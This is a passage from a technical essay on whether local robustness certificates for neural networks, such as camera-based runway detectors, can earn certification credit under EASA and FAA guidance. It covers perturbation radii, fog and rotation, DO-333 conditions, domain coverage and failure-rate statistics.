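|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2,700 | Practically none |
| 4 | 8 | 63 | Practically none |
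| 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 6 | 12 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

The applicant would need a radius of 12/255 (about 0.047), twice the first guess. Networks with few inputs don't have this problem. For five independent sensor readings, three standard deviations already cover 98.7% of cases.

Even a radius of 12 levels is too small if the certificate is centred on a recorded image, as it usually is. The recorded image has its own noise, so the pixel differences between it and a second frame of the same scene have a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 levels. On average, 22 pixels then differ by more than 12 levels, so almost no second frame falls inside the ball. Covering 99.8% of second frames takes a radius of 17 levels. An applicant can avoid this increase by centring the certificate on a synthetic image or on the average of many frames, which is nearly free of noise.

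The applicant also needs to justify the share of frames to cover. At 30 frames per second, 99.8% coverage leaves one frame outside the ball about every 17 seconds. That may be harmless if the system combines several frames before it acts, and the network doesn't necessarily fail on a frame outside the ball. Limiting uncovered frames to one per 100,000 flight hours would require a radius of about 8.3 standard deviations. No practical measurement could confirm that the noise still follows a normal distribution that far out.

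Small errors in the specified standard deviation also matter. If the true value is 2.2 levels instead of 2, the share of frames outside the 12-level ball rises from 0.2% to 4.8%. A stuck pixel is worse, because one white dot on a dark background puts the whole image outside any useful ball. ISO/IEC's one-pixel question describes that fault much better than a max-norm radius.

The calculation can also start from the proven bound and work back to the sensor noise it allows. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) treats a perturbation bound as a contract between two design teams. One team proves that the network tolerates sensor errors up to the bound, and the other designs the sensors to stay within it. If the network team could prove robustness only to 2 grey levels, the camera's noise would need a standard deviation of about a third of a level. Since normally distributed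 noise has no maximum, the sensor team could promise only that errors will stay within the bound with a stated probability.

Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels before the network can also help. It reduces the standard deviation from 2 levels to 0.5, and the radius needed for 99.8% coverage from 12 levels to just under 3. But it removes detail, which a runway detector needs most when the runway is far away and small.

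### What else the ball contains

A ball large enough to contain the noise also contains many patterns that noise would hardly ever produce. In one, a runway-shaped patch of grass is 12 levels brighter and everything around it is 12 levels darker. A person could probably see that faint runway, so if a verification tool returned the image as a counterexample, the network's answer might not be wrong.

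The trials suggest that most camera networks cannot currently be proved robust at such a radius. Elboher and colleagues proved robustness for only 21% of images at slightly more than 12 levels, and proofs for the crater and runway-detection networks mostly failed at 2 levels or less.

Switching to the Euclidean norm doesn't solve the problem. This norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, fits independent noise more closely. Nearly every noisy image from this camera is about 2,000 grey levels from the clean one, so a Euclidean ball of radius 2,005 contains almost all of them. But the ball also contains images in which the whole change falls on a few pixels, and it is large enough for a black patch of 7 by 8 pixels to turn white. On a distant runway, a change like that could hide a threshold marking.

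Another option is to drop the requirement for a proof about every image in the set. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes measuring *adversarial density*, the share of the perturbation set on which the network's answer changes. If the applicant samples from the camera's actual noise distribution, the faint runway will almost never appear. The result is a statistical estimate, not a certificate. Cofer lists a related technique, in which developers identify the much smaller region where real input data concentrates and test the network there.

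### Angles, brightness and other physical parameters

A rotation angle has a unit, so an applicant can take its range from the ODD. Suppose the ODD allows up to 5° of bank on final approach and the camera mount may be off by 0.5°. The network then has to handle rotations of up to 5.5° in either direction. A flight-test engineer can check that figure without knowing anything about neural networks, but could hardly check a max-norm radius of 0.047 the same way.

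The range each certificate has to cover depends on the image at its centre. If the aircraft was banked 3° to the right when the camera recorded a test image, the proof has to cover 2.5° of further rotation to the right and 8.5° to the left. Applying ±5.5° to every test image would leave part of the ODD uncovered on one side and go beyond it on the other.

Physical parameters fit ISO/IEC's description of a domain, which is based on attributes that a developer can use to generate new instances from an existing one. They also keep the perturbation set small, but the proofs can still be hard, with a success rate of 1% for 1° camera rotations on approach.

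Brightness needs an extra step, because an ODD would give lighting in lux and the network receives grey levels. The conversion depends on the lens, the exposure control and the sensor's response. With a fixed exposure, doubling the light roughly doubles every pixel value until the sensor saturates. The brightness perturbations in both Airbus image trials instead add the same amount to every pixel. The perturbation that Cohen and colleagues call contrast multiplies the pixel values, which is closer to a real change in light. If its largest value, 0.1, means a 10% change, that is about a seventh of a photographic stop, far less than the difference between sun and cloud. Exposure control would compensate for much of that difference, but the applicant would have to show how much.

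Changing the geometry of an image raises a separate difficulty because it can change the correct answer. Cohen and colleagues assume that their perturbations don't move the correct runway box, which is reasonable for noise and lighting. But if the camera rolls by 5°, a runway corner 300 pixels from the centre of the image moves by 26 pixels, and a detector whose output stayed the same would be wrong. The property therefore has to compare the new output with the rotated box. A label such as "car" in ISO/IEC's example needs no such correction.

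Many physical parameters also require a model of how the camera forms an image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) say in *NNLander-VeriF* that a central challenge in verifying vision-based landing is the lack of mathematical models linking an aircraft's position to its camera images. Their framework adds such a model to the network, so that engineers can use ordinary verification tools to answer questions about the landing through a series of robustness checks. The applicant then has to justify the camera model instead of a radius in grey levels.

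For networks with few inputs, a developer may not need a radius. Cofer suggests rounding the inputs of some simple systems to values in the training data, which limits or removes the question of how the network behaves between those values. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) similarly aims for agreement between a network and its intended policy at every point of a discretised input space, but notes that researchers have not yet applied formal verification to that goal. Neither approach would work on the pixels of a camera image.

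### Why weather resists both treatments

ISO/IEC 24029-2 treats robustness specifications as proxies for conditions such as weather, but clause 5.1 doesn't explain what a proxy for fog would be. The final report of the MLEAP project, published by EASA, distinguishes perturbations at the pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. A max-norm ball describes changes to pixels, whereas fog and snow change the whole scene.

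Fog does have a physical unit, since an ODD can specify visibility in metres. The difficulty is getting from metres to pixels. In a standard model of uniform fog with visibility V, the share of an object's light that reaches a camera at distance d is approximately

e^(−3d/V).

When the visibility is 1,000 metres, 55% of the light from an object 200 metres away gets through the fog, but only 5% from one at 1,000 metres. The near end of a runway loses almost half its contrast while the far end nearly disappears. The developer therefore needs the distance to everything in a test image to compute its foggy version, and the image doesn't record those distances. The aircraft's position could supply them for a flat runway, but distance alone doesn't account for the patches in real fog or the glow it spreads around lights.

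Dense fog can also change the correct answer. If a network classifies the runway as visible or not visible, its output should change at some point as the fog thickens. The developer has to choose that point before asking for a proof, and experienced pilots may disagree about where it is.

Snow is even harder to specify as a perturbation. It hides runway markings, changes the colour of the ground and blurs the edges of the pavement, and its depth in centimetres is a poor guide to how any of this will look. No single parameter captures these effects, and a ball large enough to contain them would also contain almost every other image. This is a good reason for EASA to anticipate test cases for such conditions. Cofer asks whether developers could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space" when they measure how complete a training dataset is. Defining perturbations in scenario space would help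 too, but it depends on simulated scenes that resemble real ones.

### Should the documents fix a number?

The main argument for leaving the radius open is that no single value suits every system. By the calculation above, a camera with noise of 1 grey level needs a radius of 6 levels, and one with noise of 4 needs 24. A fixed radius of 12 would be needlessly strict for the first camera and too small for the second.

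A fixed radius would also prevent the trade-off in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, where a better sensor can make up for a less robust network. Networks for some tasks might not be able to meet it at all. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* observes that, for any network and input, some perturbations above a certain size will change the answer. For a runway that fills only a few pixels, that size may be very small however well the developer trains the network.

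However, an applicant who is free to choose the radius can choose one at which the network passes. For the crater network, increasing the radius by one grey level reduced the share of images proved stable from 92% to 12%. An applicant could truthfully report only the 92% figure, and a reader without the sensor's specification would have no reason to object.

Results are also hard to compare when the radius is left open. The verification competition avoids this by specifying the network, the property and the size of the perturbation for each problem before any tool runs, so every tool is tested on the same problem. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues also stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the stated set, because enlarging the set by a small tolerance can make a true property false. In certification, the applicant proposes the radius for testing its own network,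 so an authority has to examine that choice as carefully as the proof.

Choosing among networks is less of a concern than changing the radius after seeing the results, which weakens the requirement without improving the network. Retraining can change the results greatly, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* implies, so a developer could train many networks and submit the best. That is acceptable if the radius was already set, because the network that passes is the one that will fly. The developer should still check that network on images that played no part in the selection.

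A fixed rule for deriving the radius would be better than a universal radius. An authority could require the applicant to use measured noise from the worst lighting in the ODD, cover a stated share of frames, and account for noise in the centre image. Each camera would then get its own radius, and the applicant would have little room to adjust it afterwards. Similar rules could cover angles and distances, which an ODD can specify directly. Snow and fog would still need case-by-case judgement until developers have image models that an authority trusts.

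## Whether a local certificate counts as safety assurance

After an applicant justifies a radius and proves robustness at it, the authority decides whether the proof counts towards an objective. If it does, the applicant receives *certification credit* and may be able to leave out other work. Neither EASA nor the FAA has published a rule that gives credit for a local robustness certificate. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness (LM-13), gives them as an example for checking conversion (IMP-06) and doesn't mention them for stability (LM-12). The FAA decides on credit project by project.

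Conventional airborne software was once in the same position, but it now has written conditions for giving credit to proofs. These conditions are a useful test for network certificates.

### How proofs earned credit in ordinary software

DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the airborne software standard, mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative to the usual methods. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) explains that applicants had to persuade the certification authority themselves to accept formal methods. Airbus did so for the A380, apparently with some difficulty.

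RTCA, the American body that publishes DO-178, and EUROCAE then wrote a supplement on formal methods, released with DO-178C in late 2011 as DO-333 in the United States and ED-216 in Europe. The drafting group included FAA and EASA staff, as well as Cofer and Fabre, who later wrote with Bezzecchi about certifying machine learning. According to NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC*, applicants can now get credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative.

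*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus uses proofs in place of unit tests, which check one function of a program at a time. An engineer writes down what inputs the function may receive and what it must return, and a tool tries to prove that the code complies. For a function that limits a rudder command, the rule might be that the output equals the input between −30 and 30 degrees and the nearest limit otherwise. Such a rule specifies the correct output for every permitted input, whereas a robustness property only limits how far the output may move. Airbus has replaced some tests this way for critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M.

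The supplement did not lead to rapid adoption. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) reported that no certification project had yet acknowledged using the supplement, and attributed this to a lack of consensus on how to apply it. Moy manages a proof product at the software company AdaCore and so had reason to report a success.

### The conditions, applied to a network

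The table compares a typical set of certificates around test images with the conditions for ordinary software. The conditions come from Joyce and from *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who helped draft the supplement. The right-hand column is an assessment by analogy, because the supplement was not written for neural networks.

| Condition | Local certificates around test images |
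|---|---|
| The notation has an exact mathematical meaning | Met |
| The method is sound | Possible, but the applicant must justify the tool and its arithmetic |
| The applicant has justified every assumption | Depends on the reasons for the perturbation set and radius |
| The formal statement is at least as strong as the written requirement | Not met if the requirement covers the whole ODD |
| The set of requirements is complete | Not met for images; possible for some networks with few inputs |
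| The code has no unintended data flow and no code without a purpose | Not addressed |
| The property survives translation into the executable program | Possible, with extra work |
| Some testing remains | Compatible |

The fourth condition causes the most trouble. Suppose the requirement is that camera noise must not change a runway detector's output anywhere in the ODD, and the applicant formalises it as robustness at 1,000 test images. A network could be robust at all 1,000 images and still fail on another. Rewriting the requirement to cover only those images would remove the mismatch, but the applicant would then have to explain how the weaker requirement keeps the aircraft safe.

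Completeness means that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. The rudder rule does this, but nobody can write such a rule for every image a camera might record. According to Brown and colleagues, an applicant who cannot show completeness must go back to measuring structural coverage. *Relation to safety standards*, a page by the analysis tool vendor AbsInt, adds that any low-level testing of a component's low-level requirements also makes structural coverage necessary again for the whole component. For a neural network, measuring structural coverage offers almost no protection, because a single test can exercise all the code.

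A published theorem is not enough to establish soundness. Tools that support the analysis may also need *qualification*, a documented demonstration that engineers can rely on their results. Joyce asks what objective evidence of soundness an applicant should give an authority, which the supplement does not specify. NASA sponsored a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a model checker, and NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* describes a similar exercise with two tool sets and a study of soundness problems. Developers of network verifiers, which still return some wrong answers in competitions, could use these exercises as models.

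The supplement is well suited to verifying the implementation. If engineers treat the trained weights and layer formulas as low-level requirements, they can use conventional proof tools to show that the aircraft's code computes those formulas. This would be evidence that the code implements the network correctly, but a correctly implemented network can still mistake a taxiway for a runway.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an explanatory paper with no official status, states that using formal methods doesn't change the objectives for verifying the executable program. It changes only how the applicant shows that the verification was sufficient. By analogy, local robustness certificates could be a new way to meet LM-12, but the applicant would still have to show that they cover enough of the ODD.

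### No documented approval

No publicly documented approval of an aircraft system appears to have accepted a local robustness certificate as evidence. Undocumented cases may exist, because applicants rarely publish what they submit. The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a cruise-altitude network comes closest, but the published account mentions test results and no proofs.

Regulators have had few opportunities to grant such an approval. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* (November 2024) that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in entertainment systems. In an undated article, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first EASA-approved applications within 12 months, starting with systems that warn of runway overruns. An undated Daedalean timeline shows an FAA issue paper and an EASA Certification Review Item in April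 2022, with certification of a specific application still to come.

Even so, applicants don't have to wait for a general rule, since the authorities accepted Airbus's proofs on the A380 years before DO-333 existed. But those proofs showed that code met complete, written requirements, which most neural network developers don't have.

### What certificates add to testing

The best argument for certificates is that they cover every input in the perturbation set. AbsInt quotes DO-178C as stating that "testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors". According to Brown and colleagues, a proof may verify a requirement containing "always" or "never", which a finite set of tests cannot in general do. One such requirement is that noise of a given size never changes the label of a given image.

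Verification also exposes failures that an ordinary test set misses. In the taxiing trial by Elboher and colleagues, a conventional test would have passed all 1,097 images in the noise analysis, even though noise of at most 0.05 could change the label of 325 of them.

Cofer reports a more alarming example from a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Engineers used the solver Marabou to confirm that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction at less than 2,750 metres, but they also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The rules they checked covered whole ranges of encounters, so the example supports formal verification in general more than it supports local certificates, which cover small balls around test points.

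A developer who only wants to find failures may not need a proof tool. In the Airbus load study, a quick attack found every unstable point, and proofs were needed only to show that the remaining points were stable.

Certificates can also help to check conversion for aircraft hardware. Suppose the converted version of the two-input network from the first section stores one weight as 0.99 instead of 1:

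f̃(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(0.99x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

In the ball of radius 0.3 around (1, 0.5), x₁ is at most 1.3, so conversion changes the output by at most 0.01 × 1.3 = 0.013. The original output is at least 0.4 there, so the converted output stays above 0.38 and the label is still A throughout the ball. A real network needs a tool to add up such differences, and those from rounding, across its layers.

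Moy describes a practical check for ordinary software, in which engineers run integration tests with the proven rules enabled as runtime checks. A translation error that breaks a rule will then very probably show up. This could be adapted to a network by running the inference model on inputs sampled from each certified ball and confirming that the outputs stay within the proven limits. It would be a test rather than a proof, but it would use the actual hardware.

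### How many balls cover a domain

The most common objection is that local certificates cover far too little. Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A max-norm ball of radius 0.01 is 0.02 wide, so 50 fit along each axis and covering the domain takes

50⁵ = 312,500,000 balls.

That is a lot of proofs, but running them could be feasible. At a hundredth of a second per proof, one processor would need 36 days and a hundred would need about nine hours.

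Splitting methods can do much better, because they need small boxes mainly near the borders between answers. A flat border parallel to one side of the domain passes through about 50⁴, or 6.25 million, of the small balls. The tool can cover much of the remaining space with larger boxes. For the boxes on the border, the applicant needs another requirement, such as agreement with a reference algorithm.

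The MLEAP consortium's proofs for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks covered whole ranges of inputs, which shows that this approach is realistic. The coverage objection is therefore weak for small networks with few inputs, provided the applicant covers the whole domain rather than only the test points.

For images the objection is decisive. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Even with a generous radius of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, five balls fit along each axis and the total is

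5⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁵⁴⁸.

Splitting doesn't rescue this calculation, because a single flat border would still cross about 10⁵⁴⁷ balls.

Supporters of certificates can fairly reply that nearly all of those balls contain static that no working camera would record, and that a runway detector has to handle only the tiny fraction of images that can occur in service. But nobody can describe those images exactly in mathematical terms, so a verification tool cannot be set to cover them. Certifying over ranges of the aircraft's position and heading instead of pixels avoids this problem only if the applicant can justify the camera model.

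### A stable answer can be wrong

Another objection is that a certificate doesn't show that the unchanged answer is right. In MLEAP's inspection trial, even the 44 wrong detections were stable.

Luettig and colleagues describe a case in which the correct answer could not be determined from the input. Their network identifies the colour of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in an aircraft from electrical measurements. The robustness data happened to include a different type of green LED that behaves electrically like a blue one, and the network confused the two. A certificate around such a measurement could prove that the network classifies every nearby reading as blue, even though all of those answers would be wrong. The same network also misclassified every motor and empty socket, mostly with 100% confidence.

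The usual reply is to certify only points whose correct answer is known. If the label at the centre is correct and the true label is the same throughout the ball, a certificate does prove that the network is right on every input in the ball. For a network that estimates a quantity, the contribution can be written out. Let g(x) be the true value. Then

|f(x′) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x′)|.

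The certificate limits how far a perturbation can shift the network's output, an ordinary test measures the error on the clean input, and engineering knowledge has to limit how much the true value can change. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line. If noise within the certified ball can shift the estimate by at most 0.5 metres, the error on the clean test image is 0.3 metres, and the noise doesn't change the true distance, then the error is at most 0.8 metres for every image in the ball.

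This reply works well for sensor noise, where the third term is zero. It is weaker for fog, rotation and camera movement, which can change the correct answer. It also depends on trustworthy labels, so it cannot help with the green LED if the person labelling the data makes the same mistake as the network.

When a network replaces an existing algorithm, a tool could try to prove that the network's output stays within a set tolerance of the algorithm's output throughout a region. If the algorithm is correct, this proof would directly show that the network is correct in that region, and the developer would not need a separate robustness property there.

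### From certified points to failure rates

Safety engineers also object that a collection of certificates doesn't give a probability of failure. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report intended to inform the FAA, makes a similar point about performance metrics in general, which it says "do not readily relate to safety objectives".

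Statistics can supply part of the link. Let p be the share of operational inputs that a tool cannot certify at the chosen radius. If an applicant draws N inputs independently from operation, the probability that all of them certify is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If more than about 3/N of inputs would fail certification, the probability that N randomly sampled points all pass is below 5%. An applicant who certifies all N points can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of inputs would fail. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 points, or about 474,000 if one of them fails.

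Computing time varies widely between networks. At the speed of Airbus's faster load network, 300,000 points would take 83 minutes. MLEAP's inspection network needed about half an hour per image, so 300,000 images would take one machine about 17 years.

This is still a statistical claim, even though each certificate is a mathematical proof. Each proof covers the inputs in one ball, and the sampling argument extends the result to unchecked points. An ordinary test of 300,000 inputs with no errors would support the same bound of 10⁻⁵ on the error rate.

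A certificate that includes the correct label shows more than an ordinary test does, because it requires the network to be right throughout the ball rather than at one point. If the camera later produces a different kind of noise that stays within the radius, the certified result still applies to the same scenes. The ordinary test result might not, because it was measured with the old noise.

Both results hold only if the sample represents operating conditions. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 300,000 frames in under three hours, but like the overlapping bearing windows, these frames are far from independent. Agogino and colleagues note that conditions in use are rarely exactly the same as those during development. If the sample contains no approaches into low sun, certifying more of its images won't show how the network behaves in those conditions.

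The uncertified share of frames must also be converted to a rate per flight hour before it can be compared with aviation limits. At 30 frames per second, an uncertified share of 10⁻⁵ allows about one uncertified frame per hour on average. The limit for a major failure condition is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing that uncertified frames stay within that limit would require testing about 32 billion independent points without a failure, which is more than any test campaign could cover.

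That comparison is harsh, because an uncertified frame is not a system failure. The tool may have been inconclusive, the damaging noise pattern may never occur, and the system may combine many frames before it acts. The applicant can use these arguments to relax the target, but has to support each with evidence about the system that the certificates don't provide.

Certification authorities ask for development assurance from conventional software, not a measured failure rate, so a local certificate can contribute to that assurance without a probability attached. But conventional assurance also relies on complete requirements and traceable code, and a neural network has neither. A certificate therefore has to be combined with other new evidence, and the authorities have not settled how much of that evidence they need.

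### How much evidence is enough

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center wrote in February 2026 that "there are no certification processes available for AI-based systems in aviation". They meant that existing standards are insufficient and the new ones are unfinished, so an applicant cannot look up how many certificates to provide.

In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected applicants to use extensive testing on varied and difficult data, along with theoretical analyses such as "robustness guarantees", to show that a network will cope with new inputs. On that view, certificates supplement this testing rather than replace it. Bezzecchi and colleagues also reported a current consensus that machine learning "needs more proven reliability before it can shoulder the highest safety burden".

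Luettig and colleagues list the sufficiency of verification as an open research question. They applied EASA's objectives to their LED network and counted LM-12 and LM-13 as covered, although they had checked robustness by measuring LEDs at different temperatures and cable lengths, not by proof. This was their own judgement, not an authority's, but it suggests that engineers can read the stability objective as satisfied without certificates. They also built a safety argument for a DAL A version that controls emergency lighting. One gap they marked in it was the lack of any measure of how much test data is enough, which a set of local certificates would not provide.

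Agogino and colleagues at NASA include formal methods among the relevant kinds of evidence. They propose that a network is robust if it maintains its intended behaviour under bounded changes to its input, a definition that a certificate fits closely. They exempt the borders between labels, which EASA's LM-12 does not do explicitly. But they deliberately leave open what evidence would be sufficient for a given level of criticality, which they planned to address in a later revision.

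Some engineers would judge the system mainly by its external behaviour. An interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* sees no need to reinvent assurance and wants to verify each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whether or not it contains a neural network. A certificate describes behaviour, so it fits this approach, but only if someone can explain how a changed output would affect the aircraft.

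Cofer, who has worked on both DO-333 and neural network verification, would let formal methods support simple sensor networks up to DAL A, but wrote in 2023 that "complex NN will not yet be able to satisfy these objectives". The coverage arithmetic supports treating simple and complex networks differently, although EASA's initial limit of DAL C applies to both.
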